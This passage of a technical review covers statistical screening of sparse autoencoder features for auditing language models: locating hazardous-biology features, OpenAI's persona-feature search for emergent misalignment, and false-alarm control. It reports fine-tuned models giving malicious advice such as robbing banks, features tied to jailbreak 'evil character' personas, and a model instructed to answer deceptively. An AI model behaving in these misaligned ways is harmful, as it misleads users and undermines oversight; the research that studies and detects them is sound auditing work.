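A large feature set could behave the same way, because it contains many closely related features. Templeton and colleagues found that a single San Francisco feature in their set of 1 million corresponded to eleven narrower ones in their set of 34 million. If more than 2,546 features pass the first screen, the algorithm stops before a second pass, and all twenty partitions return the same list.

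It therefore makes sense to screen the whole set first, with a threshold based on how many false alarms the auditor can accept. The auditor can then run the random-block version to see whether it adds anything.

### Pooling and confirming

Cheng and colleagues drop any feature that appears on only one of the T lists. An auditor who is more worried about misses can keep these features and add them to those that passed the whole-set screen, because the next step tests every candidate on new prompts.

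Those prompts could come from WMDP itself. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) divides each WMDP subject into four parts, using 20% of the questions to locate a capability and a different 20% for the final test. With so few questions, holding some back makes the screen miss more real features. Suppose the auditor sets aside a fifth of the 2,546 and confirms a feature if its correlation in that fifth has the same sign as before and is large enough that an unrelated feature would pass 1% of the time. A feature with a true correlation of 0.12 then passes the whole-set screen at α = 0.5 about 42% of the time, down from 67%, and passes both steps 28% of the time.

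Confirming on a different kind of text avoids this loss. The auditor could search with all 2,546 questions and confirm on 2,000 abstracts, half on expert virology and half on general biology. Of 1,000 features that survived the search by chance, about ten would pass the same 1% test. A feature whose true correlation is still 0.10 in the abstracts would pass about 98% of the time. Changing the format also helps remove features that respond to something peculiar to exam questions. But a real feature may fail if it responds to hazardous questions and not to virology abstracts.

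A confirmed feature may respond only to the subject matter, so the auditor finishes with a causal test. The auditor suppresses the confirmed features and checks whether the model gets worse at the hazardous questions while still answering the harmless ones. The best questions for this test are the 868 biology questions that O'Brien and colleagues kept after removing those that three language models could guess from the options alone.

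### A recovery test

Before trusting a short or empty list, the auditor needs to know how well the search finds features that do correlate with the label. The auditor can estimate this by adding artificial features whose true correlation with the label is known, running the whole search, and counting how many it finds. Cheng and colleagues measured accuracy this way on simulated data, but the auditor can add the features to the real table, which preserves the actual correlations among the other features.

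1. Choose five strengths, such as true correlations of 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.12 and 0.15.
2. Create two artificial columns at each strength. For a correlation of 0.10, a column could fire at random, always with the same strength, on 7.2% of hazardous prompts and 2.8% of harmless ones.
3. Add the ten columns to the table and run the whole search, including the partitions, pooling and confirmation. Give each artificial column matching values on the confirmation prompts.
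4. Repeat this 100 times with new columns, and report the share found at each strength.

The firing must be random. If the auditor set a column's correlation in the sample to exactly 0.10, a threshold of 0.104 would reject it every time, and the test would not measure the effect of sampling error.

Adding only ten columns per run keeps them from dominating the search, because together they explain about 10% of the label's variance. Two hundred columns with a correlation of 0.10 would explain about two-thirds of the variance and leave little residual for the later passes.

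One hundred runs give 200 artificial features at each strength, so each reported share has a standard error of at most 3.5 percentage points. According to the threshold table, the first pass with seven blocks should find about 79% of the features at strength 0.12. If the test finds only 60%, the auditor should report 60% and look for the reason. The artificial features should also vary in how often they fire, since a feature that fires on very few prompts cannot reach the higher correlations.

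This test covers the statistics but not the autoencoder, which may have no feature for the knowledge in question. To test both, the auditor can teach a copy of the model some harmless invented facts and then search for them.

In *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs*, Hatua, Cano and Subudhi (2026) ran a similar experiment. They trained four small language models on profiles of fictional authors and built sets of 4,000 to 64,000 features for every layer. For each of 19 authors, they ranked the features by how much more active they were, on average, on questions about that author than on questions about other authors. They then suppressed up to 500 of the top features and measured how much the model's prediction error rose on each group of questions.

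With 4,000 features, the error of Llama 3.2 1B rose about 3.1 times as much on the chosen author as on the others, and with 64,000 features it rose 6.1 times as much. The ratio rose from 1.1 to 5.5 for GPT-2 Large but fell from 2.3 to 2.0 for GPT-2 Small. In these tests, a simple ranking by difference found features tied to the planted knowledge, and larger feature sets helped in the larger models. The results also varied from layer to layer with no pattern common to all the models, which is a concern for this search because it covers only one layer.

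Nobody knows which features should carry the facts about an invented author, so this kind of test cannot measure what share of the relevant features the screen found. It shows only whether the selected features matter.

The auditor can also run the search on a model known to lack the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. When the filtered models had to judge each answer without seeing the other options, they scored near chance. An auditor could train an autoencoder on each kind of model and screen both with the same questions. If the filtered model has equally strong features, those features probably track a question's topic, because that model never learned most of the answers.

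### Earlier searches for biology-related features

Templeton and colleagues usually gave Claude 3 Sonnet one or a few prompts on a subject, rather than a large labelled table, and looked at the features that fired most strongly. Often they kept only features that fired on every prompt about the subject and on none of a set of contrasting prompts. In one case, they fitted a linear classifier to a small set of labelled examples to find a feature for insecure code.

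These searches found a feature related to producing biological weapons. Templeton and colleagues show texts that activate it, but their steering example for dangerous content uses a different feature, which responds to scam emails. They say that the existence of such features should not change anyone's view of how dangerous a model is, since one would expect a model trained on diverse text to have them. The method was good at finding examples, but it gives no estimate of how many relevant features it missed.

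Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, came closer to a screen. They wanted to remove hazardous biological knowledge from two small Gemma models, so they measured how often each feature fired on hazardous biology text and on Wikipedia articles. They discarded every feature that fired too often on the articles (for example, on more than 1% of tokens) and ranked the rest by their firing rate on the hazardous text.

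This rule differs from ranking by correlation and can miss relevant features. If hazardous and ordinary tokens are equally common, a feature that fires on 40% of hazardous tokens and 2% of ordinary ones has a correlation of about 0.47 with the label. A 1% cut-off on ordinary tokens would discard it.

Farrell and colleagues counted a question as known only if the model answered it correctly in all 24 orders of the options. The smaller model, gemma-2b-it, got 560 of the 1,273 questions right in the original order but only 172 in all 24. Setting a feature to zero had no noticeable effect on the model's answers, but forcing the feature to a negative value whenever it fired changed some of them.

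Suppressing 10 to 20 features in gemma-2-2b-it removed much of the measured knowledge. Compared with an existing fine-tuning method that lowered the biology score by a similar amount, suppression hurt performance on unrelated exam questions more, but sometimes increased prediction error on ordinary web text less.

The feature Farrell and colleagues studied most closely fires on text about evolution, natural selection and mutation. Suppressing it made the smaller model answer a WMDP question wrongly, so the feature affects the benchmark score. But evolution is part of any biology course, and the exam questions they used to check for side effects covered history, geography, computer science and ageing. The experiment shows that features can control biological knowledge, but it doesn't distinguish hazardous knowledge from ordinary knowledge.

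Later researchers have been more hopeful about using features for this purpose. Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, also used WMDP to find features in a small Gemma model, and report that steering with those features made the model worse at harmful questions but preserved its performance on harmless ones. *CRISP* added the closer contrast between kinds of biology, and used half of the WMDP questions to choose settings and the other half for the final test.

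*Auditing Post-Training Unlearning in Diffusion Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies similar scoring to diffusion language models, using autoencoders with 65,536 features at three layers. It compares feature activity on 540 cybersecurity texts and 540 Wikipedia excerpts, with 64 randomly chosen features as a control. Its tests include all 1,273 WMDP biology questions. The random control is worth copying because suppressing almost any feature strongly enough can damage a model. Farrell and colleagues tested randomly chosen features that were active on a hazardous question, and found that suppressing some of them also removed knowledge, but with large side effects.

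These studies show that simple contrasts find useful features. None of them tested how well a search recovers features of known strength, so an auditor cannot use their results to estimate how many useful features a search would miss.

### Would an ordinary classifier do better?

If the auditor can label 2,546 questions, a linear probe (a simple classifier trained directly on the model's activations) can learn the distinction from those labels without an autoencoder. Searching millions of features may therefore seem pointless.

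Evidence from Kantamneni and colleagues supports this objection. To build their feature-based probes, they first ran what amounts to a screen, keeping the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between the two classes. They then fitted a logistic regression to those features and compared it with five kinds of classifier trained on the activations of Gemma-2-9B. With plenty of balanced data, the feature-based probe did best on the validation data in only 14 of 113 tasks, and adding it to the classifiers they could choose from slightly lowered average performance on the test data.

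It also did not help when examples were scarce or one class was rare, and it often did worse when the test prompts differed from the training prompts. Peng and colleagues suggest this is because an autoencoder only approximates the activations, so its features contain less information.

An auditor who wants to flag hazardous prompts should therefore use a probe. The screen's advantage is that it returns separate features, which someone can read about, test and suppress one by one. A probe only gives each dimension of the activations a weight, and it is usually hard to tell from those weights what the model has detected.

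Templeton and colleagues give some support to this reply. In a few case studies, they made probes from the same examples they had used to find features. For each probe, they took the average activations on relevant prompts and subtracted the average on contrasting prompts. They could not tell what any of the probes represented by reading the texts that activated them most, and steering with the probes usually failed even where steering with the feature worked. But they warn that this result may not hold in general, and they used only a few examples per probe, so a probe trained on 2,546 questions could do much better.

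Kantamneni and colleagues also question whether features have a special advantage in explaining data. They used features to find mislabelled examples and misleading patterns in their data sets, then got similar results with simple methods that needed no autoencoder.

A feature's name also doesn't guarantee that it is relevant. In a task that asked whether a sentence contained the phrase "living room", the eight features with the largest difference in average activation included one for objects and materials used in scientific experiments. In a biosecurity screen, a similar feature would look plausible even if it were just as irrelevant.

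The auditor can check the screen by training three classifiers as probes and comparing them on new questions. One uses the full activations, one uses the features that survived the screen, and one uses the same number of randomly chosen active features. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* includes a similar comparison between full activations and 20 random features. If the surviving features predict no better than the random ones, the screen has found little of use. If they beat the random features but fall well short of the full activations, the model represents something about the hazard that the screen missed or the feature set does not contain.

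## OpenAI's search of 2.1 million features for causes of misalignment

Researchers at OpenAI started from a change in a model's behaviour and looked for the features behind it, whereas the biology searches looked for features that fire on a chosen subject. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) quickly scored 2.1 million features, then steered the model with the top 1,000 to see which ones altered its behaviour. This was a large screen followed by a causal test, although it used neither random blocks nor a threshold based on chance.

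### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-4o (training it further on a small data set) to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning on bad advice about a narrow subject has the same effect. In an example from OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a user asks for ten quick ways to get money. The original GPT-4o starts with freelance work and selling valuables. A version fine-tuned on bad car-maintenance advice starts with robbing a bank, running a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

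Wang and colleagues produced the effect with bad advice on eight subjects, including health, law and personal finance. They gave each model 44 open-ended prompts, and its misalignment score is the share of answers that a grading model judged to show harmful intent or promote illegal or unethical acts. The original GPT-4o scored 0% and the insecure-code model 20%. Eight of the bad-advice models, covering four subjects, scored between 56% and 71%.

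### From 2.1 million features to ten

The features came from a sparse autoencoder trained on a middle layer of GPT-4o's base model. The search had four steps:

1. Run the 44 prompts through the original model and a fine-tuned one. For each feature, average the activation over all tokens outside the system message, and subtract the first average from the second.
2. Average this increase over nine misaligned models, one for each of the eight subjects and one for insecure code. Keep the 1,000 features with the largest average increase.
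3. Steer the original model with each of the 1,000 features in turn, adding a vector 0.4 times as long as a typical activation vector. Keep the 40 features that cause the most misalignment.
4. Try 15 steering strengths on each of the 40, and use the highest one that leaves no more than 10% of answers incoherent. Keep the ten features that cause the most misalignment at that strength.

The incoherence limit excludes steering that merely garbles the model's answers. The next table lists the ten features. Its last column comes from a second ranking, described below, which used the fine-tuning data instead of the 44 prompts.

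| Feature | Rank by increase | Misalignment when steered | Rank on fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic persona | 10 | 57% | 58 |
| Sarcastic advice | 89 | 43% | 73 |
| Sarcasm and satire | 31 | 38% | 45 |
| Sarcasm in fiction | 55 | 23% | 47 |
| "What not to do" | 340 | 15% | 795 |
| Conflict in fiction | 274 | 9% | outside top 1,000 |
| Miscellaneous fiction | 401 | 8% | 573 |
| Understatement | 249 | 7% | 322 |
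| Scathing reviews | 269 | 6% | 316 |
| First-person narrative | 573 | 6% | outside top 1,000 |

None of the nine features with the largest increases reached the final ten, so an auditor who examined only those nine would have missed all ten. A long shortlist was practical because steering tests could sort it. Dupré la Tour and Mossing, two of the researchers, later explained that steering took too much computation to run on every feature. At one answer per prompt, testing 1,000 features takes 44,000 answers, and testing all 2.1 million would take 92 million.

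### The toxic persona feature

The strongest of the ten features fires on quotations from morally questionable characters and jailbreaks that tell the model to play a character without rules. Steering GPT-4o towards it produced answers in the style of a comic villain. Steering the misaligned models away from it reduced their misalignment by varying amounts. OpenAI reports almost complete suppression in the insecure-code model but less in the model trained on bad legal advice.

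This one feature reproduces only some of the effects of fine-tuning. Steering towards it led to illegal recommendations 54% of the time but never to factual errors, while the eight bad-advice models made factual errors on 61% to 92% of the relevant tests. The sarcasm and satire feature caused some factual errors, so several features probably contribute to the overall change.

The toxic persona feature's activation also rose more in every model trained on bad data than in any model trained on good data, so it perfectly separated misaligned models from aligned ones. This would be weak evidence by itself in a search of 2.1 million features. With 17 misaligned and 9 aligned models, one for each data set, a feature whose activation changes at random has about a 1 in 3.1 million chance of separating them perfectly in the right direction, so 0.7 of 2.1 million independent features would be expected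 to do so by luck. The result is more convincing because Wang and colleagues had chosen the feature by other means, and because the models trained on good advice and on subtly bad advice were not used in the ranking.

The toxic persona feature could also serve as an early warning, because its activation rose substantially when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad and the misalignment score was still zero. Misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. But the feature was not very active in models fine-tuned on human-written data, some of which gave misaligned and often incoherent answers. Wang and colleagues think this is a different phenomenon. An auditor who monitored only this feature could have missed their misalignment.

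### Why 44 prompts were enough

Under Cheng and colleagues' size rule, 44 examples are enough to screen only about 44^1.97 ≈ 1,700 features at once. Counting each prompt twice, before and after fine-tuning, gives 88 rows and raises the limit to about 6,800, still far below 2.1 million. For 88 rows and 2.1 million features, their formula gives a correlation threshold of roughly 0.54. A feature would reach that threshold only if fine-tuning raised its activation by about 1.3 standard deviations.

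The before-and-after design explains much of the search's success. The search used the same prompts before and after fine-tuning, so it did not need to match dangerous prompts with harmless ones. If a feature's values before and after fine-tuning have a correlation of 0.95 across prompts, comparing them prompt by prompt estimates the average change as precisely as using 880 prompts in each of two separate groups.

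As a result, most of the false alarms on the shortlist were probably features that fine-tuning had changed for reasons that had little to do with misalignment, rather than accidents of sampling. Averaging over nine models helped remove some of these false alarms. For example, a feature for car parts might rise sharply after training on bad car advice but hardly rise in the other eight models, so its average increase would be small.

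The effect was also large. Wang and colleagues call this a relatively straightforward audit because the misbehaviour was already known, a grading model could recognise it, and a ready-made set of prompts brought it out. The fine-tuning was brief and narrow, so misalignment was probably among the biggest changes inside the model.

To test one of these advantages, OpenAI ranked the features again using 100 examples from each fine-tuning data set instead of the 44 prompts. Eight of the ten features were still in the top 1,000, including the five strongest. The two that dropped out were weaker causes, which had raised misalignment to only 9% and 6%. This check does not estimate how many relevant features both rankings missed.

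An auditor looking for a dangerous capability will often lack these advantages. If a model learned biology during its original training, no earlier version differs only in lacking that knowledge. Steering is also harder to interpret, because it can change a model's manner but may not supply knowledge the model lacks.

### What the first search left out

The search was designed to find some causes of misalignment, so it needed only a few good features in its shortlist of 1,000. Sure screening is a stricter standard because it requires keeping every important feature. Wang and colleagues did not measure how many relevant features their shortlist missed.

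Strong causes of misalignment seem to become rarer further down the list. All ten features in the table rank in the top 573, and the chance of that would be about 0.4% if rank made no difference within the top 1,000. But finding no strong causes among the 427 features ranked 574 to 1,000 is still statistically compatible with a rate of up to 0.7%. At that rate, the remaining 2.1 million features would include nearly 15,000 as strong as those in the table. The real number is probably much smaller, but the published tests cannot show that.

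Wang and colleagues had ranked features only by how much their activation increased, which excluded every feature that became less active. Fan and Lv, by contrast, rank by absolute size. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reported steering tests on the 1,000 features whose activation had fallen most, and found relevant features among them. Many of the strongest ones fire on explanations, advice or answers to questions.

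The feature with the largest fall is most active at the marker that opens each of the assistant's replies. Restoring it brought the misalignment score below 1% in every misaligned model tested, and left fewer than 1% of answers incoherent. Every other feature that restored alignment made the answers less coherent. Many of the features that best restored alignment caused little misalignment when the researchers suppressed them in the original model. A search that tested only whether features cause misalignment could have rejected them even if they had been on the shortlist.

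Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, acknowledge a more basic weakness: the features that change most need not be the ones that cause the behaviour. They propose ranking features by attribution, an estimate of how much each one contributed to a particular answer. For feature i at token t, the attribution is

δ = −(g_t · d_i) × ((a_t − ā) · d_i),

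where a_t is the activation vector, ā is its average over many prompts and d_i is the feature's direction. The vector g_t shows how the loss on the answer would respond to a small change in the activations, and a lower loss means a more probable answer. If a feature is 2 units above its average and each extra unit lowers the loss by 0.3, its attribution is 0.6. Returning the feature to its average would then raise the loss by roughly 0.6. The same g_t serves for every feature, so scoring all 2 million is cheap.

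Dupre la Tour and Mossing took 35 prompts that a misaligned model sometimes answered well and sometimes badly, and ranked features by the difference in attribution between the good and bad answers. The top 100 features in this ranking included more that could steer a model towards or away from misalignment than the top 100 ranked by change in activation. The strongest feature, which they call "provocative", increased misalignment by 53%. It also ranked first in a separate study of a model that sometimes validated users' beliefs when it should not have.

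Attribution needs only one model, so an auditor can use it without an earlier version for comparison, but it needs examples of the bad behaviour. It also assumes that a feature's effect is proportional to the change in the feature, so it can fail when a small change makes no difference but a large one would.

### Persona features in open models

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, August 2026) repeated the search on four open models with sets of 131,000 or 262,000 features. It compared each misaligned model with one fine-tuned on good advice about the same subject. This removes changes caused by the subject or by fine-tuning in general, which Wang and colleagues' comparison with the original model did not fully remove.

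For each subject, Vetter and colleagues took the 200 features with the largest increases, read descriptions of what they respond to, and chose about 30 per model to steer. The table shows how many of these caused misalignment, and lists the misalignment rate from the strongest one beside the highest rate from fine-tuning. As in OpenAI's search, no more than 10% of answers could be incoherent under steering.

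| Model | Features steered | Caused misalignment | Highest rate, steering | Highest rate, fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | 62% | 35% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | 35% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | 25% | 23% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | 16% | 25% |

Overall, 25 of the 126 features (about 20%) worked. The strongest feature in Gemma 3 responds to attempts to turn the assistant into an "uncensored" or "evil" character, much like the toxic persona feature in GPT-4o. The basic finding therefore holds for models from more than one company.

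Vetter and colleagues found no correlation between the size of a feature's increase and how well it steered the model. They also steered three of the models with 50 features drawn at random from the same top-200 lists. At their best settings, the random features produced misaligned answers at average rates of 0.2% or less, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the features chosen by description. Most of the improvement therefore came from choosing features by their descriptions rather than from their place in the top 200.

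Choosing features by description risks missing relevant ones, as Vetter and colleagues acknowledge, because those may have innocent descriptions. In GPT-4o, the ten final features included "first-person narrative" and "understatement", which someone looking for evil characters might well have passed over.

The features that caused the most misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 did not reliably restore alignment when the researchers suppressed them. Boosting some features that fine-tuning had weakened worked better. For example, boosting a Gemma 2 feature for polite expressions of uncertainty cut misalignment from 27.5% to 1.25% in the model trained on bad medical advice.

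A second study from the same month, *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), used stricter filters before steering. It looked for features that distinguish Gemma 3 4B's default assistant from characters it plays or writes about. At most of the positions examined, the study dropped any feature that fired in fewer than 40% of samples. It also dropped features that fired about equally in every setting and those that stopped firing when the instructions were reworded. In the middle layer, the procedure reduced 31,357 active features to 225. The rewording test would suit a capability screen because it removes features that respond only to a phrase in the prompts, but the 40% rule would be unsuitable because it could remove a feature for a rare hazard before anyone had tested it.

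### Features that predict without causing

A feature can predict a label without affecting what the model does. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied this in Gemma 2 9B, instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They ranked 16,384 features twice, once by how closely each feature's direction matched that of a linear probe for truth, and once by how sensitive the model's answer was to a small change in the feature.

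Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings, although chance alone would give fewer than one. Tiwari and colleagues then ablated groups of features by subtracting their contribution from the activations. Ablating 16 features that were high in both rankings changed 13% of the answers, and ablating 54 changed 27%. Ablating features that were high only in the probe's ranking changed 6%, and ablating random features changed 1%. The model still answered "true" or "false" throughout.

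Part of this gap comes from the design, because the researchers picked the shared features partly for their influence on the answer. The 6% figure is more informative because it shows that features that rank high for predicting truth can have little effect on behaviour. Ranking by direction also ignores how active a feature is. When Tiwari and colleagues also considered activity, the 16 features they selected changed 17.6% of the answers. A correlation screen uses activity too, so it may find more causes than ranking by the probe's direction.

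Ablating even the shared features mostly made the model say "false" more often and did not switch it between lying and honesty. In a test on 800 statements, ablation changed 86 answers from "true" to "false" and only 4 from "false" to "true", and the model became no more accurate. An auditor who saw only that many answers had changed might wrongly conclude that these features control deception.

### When removing a feature changes nothing

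An ablation test can also make a relevant feature look irrelevant. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer whenever the sum of features A and B exceeds 1, and both normally have the value 2. Removing either one leaves a sum of 2, so the model still gives the dangerous answer. Removing both stops it. Attribution would miss A and B too, because a small change in either has no effect on the answer. Steering could reveal them, because if both start at zero, adding 2 to either one produces the dangerous answer.

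Something similar happens in a real model. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, tested the small model GPT-2 on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". Some autoencoder features fired much more strongly when a particular name was the right answer. The model preferred the right name by an average of 3.7 logits (the raw scores a model gives to possible next words), and ablating one of these features reduced that preference by 0.7. With fifteen such features ablated at once, the model still chose the right name on 98% of the prompts.

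Each feature therefore contributes to the answer, but the model can still answer correctly without any of the fifteen. Together they account for only 31% of the variation in the activations, and the remaining variation probably contains enough information to identify the name. If an auditor ablated fifteen features for a hazardous skill and the test score stayed the same, the auditor could not conclude that the features were irrelevant or that the model had no other way to reach the same answer.

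Munigety also found that more selective features tended to have less effect (correlation −0.56). If that figure comes from the same fifteen features, its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.83 to −0.07, so the strength of the relationship is very uncertain. Because a screen favours selective features, this evidence suggests that the highest-scoring feature may not be the most influential.

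When Munigety reworded the sentences or used new names, the features affected the answers considerably less, even where the features still fired as before. An auditor who checks only that a feature still fires on new prompts would miss this, and would also need to repeat the steering and ablation tests on those prompts.

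## Separating real signals from false alarms

Steering and ablation can show whether a feature affects behaviour, but they take too long to run on every feature that survives a large screen, so an auditor first needs to remove those that match the labels by coincidence. Pooling over random blocks doesn't remove them, because every partition uses the same prompts and labels. Statisticians deal with this by varying the examples or by adding a control unrelated to the label.

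Interpretability researchers have only begun to use these methods. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026), which checks interpretability research partly with an AI agent, found that missing statistical significance was the most common consistency failure. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of the field, still lists multiple testing for screens of thousands of neurons as work statisticians could do.

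### Splitting the examples

Fan and colleagues, whose iterated screen does not use residuals, also proposed a way to reduce false alarms. The auditor randomly splits the examples into two halves, ranks the features in each half, and keeps only those in the top d of both rankings.

Their guarantee assumes that unimportant features are exchangeable, meaning that they all have the same statistical relationship to the label and to the important features. Each unimportant feature is then equally likely to make the list in one half. If s of the p features are important, that probability is at most d/(p − s). The halves contain different examples, so the probability of making both lists is at most the square of this. Adding up over all p − s unimportant features gives at most d²/(p − s) expected false alarms. More generally, Fan and colleagues prove that the probability of r or more false alarms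 is at most

(1/r!) × (d²/(p − s))^r,

provided that d² is no larger than p − s.

With 4,000 prompts, 12 million live features and lists of 482, the chance of any false alarm is at most about 2%. This bound falls as the number of features, p, grows, but Fan and colleagues expect misses to increase. There are then more features for the same number of places on each list, and each list is based on only half the examples.

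A test of the method used 400 examples with a yes-or-no label and 1,000 independent features, six of them important. A plain screen that kept 16 features included all six in 99% of runs. The overlap of two 66-feature lists included all six in only 84%. The bound is uninformative at this size because 66²/994 is about 4.4, which is above 1.

A less strict version lengthens both lists until they share d features. It included all six important features in 91% of runs, and Fan and colleagues prove that it keeps the sure screening property under Fan and Lv's conditions. But because it always returns d features, it returns false alarms whenever fewer than d are important.

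### Stability selection

The result of a single split depends on which examples happen to fall in which half. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, average over many splits:

1. Draw a random half of the examples and run a selection method on it. Let q be the average number of features it selects.
2. Repeat this about 100 times.
3. Keep each feature that the method selects in at least a share π of the half-samples. Meinshausen and Bühlmann suggest a π between 0.6 and 0.9, and report that the exact value matters little.

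They prove that the expected number of false alarms is at most

q² / ((2π − 1)p).

The proof assumes that the selection of unimportant features is exchangeable and that the selection method does no worse than random guessing. It pairs each half-sample with the half left out. An unimportant feature has at most a q/p chance of being selected in one half, and so at most a (q/p)² chance of being selected in both halves of a pair. A feature selected in 90% of all halves must be selected in both halves of at least 80% of the pairs, and for a general threshold π this minimum share is 2π − 1. Dividing (q/p)² by 2π − 1 therefore gives an upper limit on the chance that an unimportant feature passes the threshold, and multiplying by p gives the bound.

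For q = 5,000, π = 0.9 and a set of 34 million features, the bound is about 0.9 false alarms. But the 34 million include dead features, which are not exchangeable with the rest because no screen can select them. With 12 million live features, the bound is 2.6.

Meinshausen and Bühlmann illustrated stability selection on 115 samples of a vitamin-producing bacterium, with measurements of 4,088 genes. They shuffled the values of all but six genes across the samples, using the same shuffle for each gene to preserve the correlations among the shuffled genes. A lasso tuned by cross-validation selected 14 of the shuffled genes. The first four genes stability selection picked were unshuffled, and a version that also varied the lasso's penalties at random picked all six unshuffled genes before any shuffled one.

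The gain is smaller for a screen that scores features one at a time. A feature's correlation in a half-sample is its full-sample correlation plus noise from the random draw, so requiring selection in 90% of half-samples is roughly the same as setting one stricter threshold on the full sample. The next table shows this for 4,000 prompts and 12 million live features, assuming the unimportant features are independent, normally distributed and unrelated to the label. The last two columns give the chance of keeping an important feature with a true correlation of 0.08 or 0.10.

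| Method | Expected false alarms | 0.08 | 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 482, all prompts | about 480 | 83% | 99% |
| Top 482 in both halves | 0.02 | 9% | 41% |
| Top 5,000 in 90% of half-samples | 0.004 | 11% | 52% |
| One threshold at 0.095, all prompts | 0.02 | 16% | 62% |
| One threshold at 0.082, all prompts | 2.6 | 45% | 88% |

Stability selection produces far fewer false alarms here than its bound of 2.6 allows, but it misses more real features as a result. It keeps 52% of the features with a correlation of 0.10, while a single threshold that actually produced 2.6 false alarms would keep 88%. However, the single thresholds depend on a formula for how large chance correlations can be. Splitting the examples doesn't need that formula, so it offers some protection when features are far from normally distributed.

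### When unimportant features are not alike

*Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014) explains exchangeability as essentially meaning that every unimportant feature has the same chance of selection. The assumption holds, for example, if the unimportant features are independent of all the others. Meinshausen and Bühlmann concede that it is perhaps stronger than one would wish, but add that the bound held up well in their tests on real data.

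Autoencoder features differ too much for this assumption to be safe. A feature that fires on five of 2,000 prompts cannot have a correlation above 0.05 with a balanced label, even if all five prompts are dangerous, so it will never reach the top 5,000, and features that fire more often will fill those places. If only a tenth of the live features fire often enough to reach the top 5,000, the bound rises from 2.6 false alarms to 26.

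Shah and Samworth (2011), in *Variable selection with error control*, drop both of Meinshausen and Bühlmann's assumptions. They draw the half-samples in pairs, with no overlap within a pair, and their bounds hold for any selection method and any number of pairs, even one. If the method selects a given feature with probability u in a half-sample, and the threshold π is above ½, stability selection keeps that feature with probability at most u²/(2π − 1).

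In exchange, the bound limits how many features with a low chance of selection get through, whether or not they matter, rather than how many unimportant ones do. If the prompts are badly matched, an unimportant feature that responds to prompt length might have a u of 0.9. With π = 0.9, the bound is then above 1 and gives no protection. Repeated sampling removes features that pass by luck, but not those that pass because of a misleading correlation.

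Shah and Samworth also give a bound on misses, which is rare among these methods. If π is below ½, stability selection drops a feature with probability at most (1 − u)²/(1 − 2π). Take the example with lists of 5,000 and set π to 0.3. A feature with a true correlation of about 0.107 has u = 0.9, so its chance of being missed is at most 2.5%. For a feature with a true correlation of 0.06, u is 0.2 and the formula gives 1.6, which sets no limit because a probability can't exceed 1. The guarantee therefore covers features that a screen of half the prompts would usually find anyway.

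The two bounds also need different thresholds, one above ½ and the other below it. Shah and Samworth address this by adding an assumption about the shape of the distribution of selection shares. This extends the false-alarm bound to thresholds below ½ and tightens it elsewhere. Their simulations support the assumption, though selection was less powerful when the correlation between neighbouring features was 0.75 or more.

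The tighter bound made a practical difference in a study of 62 colon tissue samples and 1,908 genes. Shah and Samworth allowed the selected set to include, on average, at most half a gene with a low chance of selection. Under the original bound, stability selection kept 1.1 genes on average, and a classifier built on them misclassified about 22% of test samples. The tighter bound allowed a lower threshold, which kept 5.1 genes on average, including useful ones the higher threshold had discarded, and cut the error to about 16%.

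An auditor can keep the random blocks and also vary the examples. *Extensions of stability selection using subsamples of observations and covariates* (2014) analyses a method that samples both examples and features, and gives bounds on its false positives and false negatives. These bounds, like Shah and Samworth's, are based on how often the underlying method selects a feature.

### Shuffled labels

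Another way to measure the role of chance is to deliberately break the link between features and labels. Cheng and colleagues' fake columns do this one feature at a time, which destroys the correlations between features. Shuffling the labels among the prompts leaves the feature table unchanged, so it preserves those correlations and the table's many zeros.

Carlson (2025), in *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, addresses the problem closest to an auditor's. The paper takes a few hundred texts from two groups, such as the treated and untreated participants in an experiment, and tests about 10,000 autoencoder features to see which appear more often in one group than in the other. Carlson notes that the tests probably depend on one another in complicated ways, which rules out methods that assume independence.

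The proposed method controls the probability of k or more false alarms, where the researcher chooses k. It subtracts each feature's mean, multiplies each text's row by its own random number drawn from a normal distribution, then recalculates all the feature scores and records the kth largest. It repeats this many times. The first threshold is the value that the kth largest score exceeds in only 5% of repetitions, and later steps may lower it. Because all the features of a text are multiplied by the same number, the threshold reflects the correlations between features.

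Carlson proves that the error control holds as the sample grows, even if p grows much faster than n, provided that log⁵(pn)/n shrinks towards zero. This ratio is about 2,250 for 4,000 prompts and 12 million features, so the theorem offers little reassurance at that size. The theorem also requires a small k, because the relevant error term grows with the eighth power of k. It therefore cannot justify a screen designed to let through 1,000 false alarms, like the one considered for the biosecurity questions.

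Carlson suggests checking the method with randomly assigned placebo labels. Any feature that passes is then a known false alarm, and an excess of them shows that k is too large. An auditor can use the same check on any screen, including one with random blocks and residuals. If the prompts come in matched pairs, the auditor should swap labels only within pairs to preserve the design. A thousand shuffles of a plain screen take about 5 × 10¹³ multiplications. Hardware that does 10¹⁵ a second can finish them in well under a minute, excluding the time to move the data.

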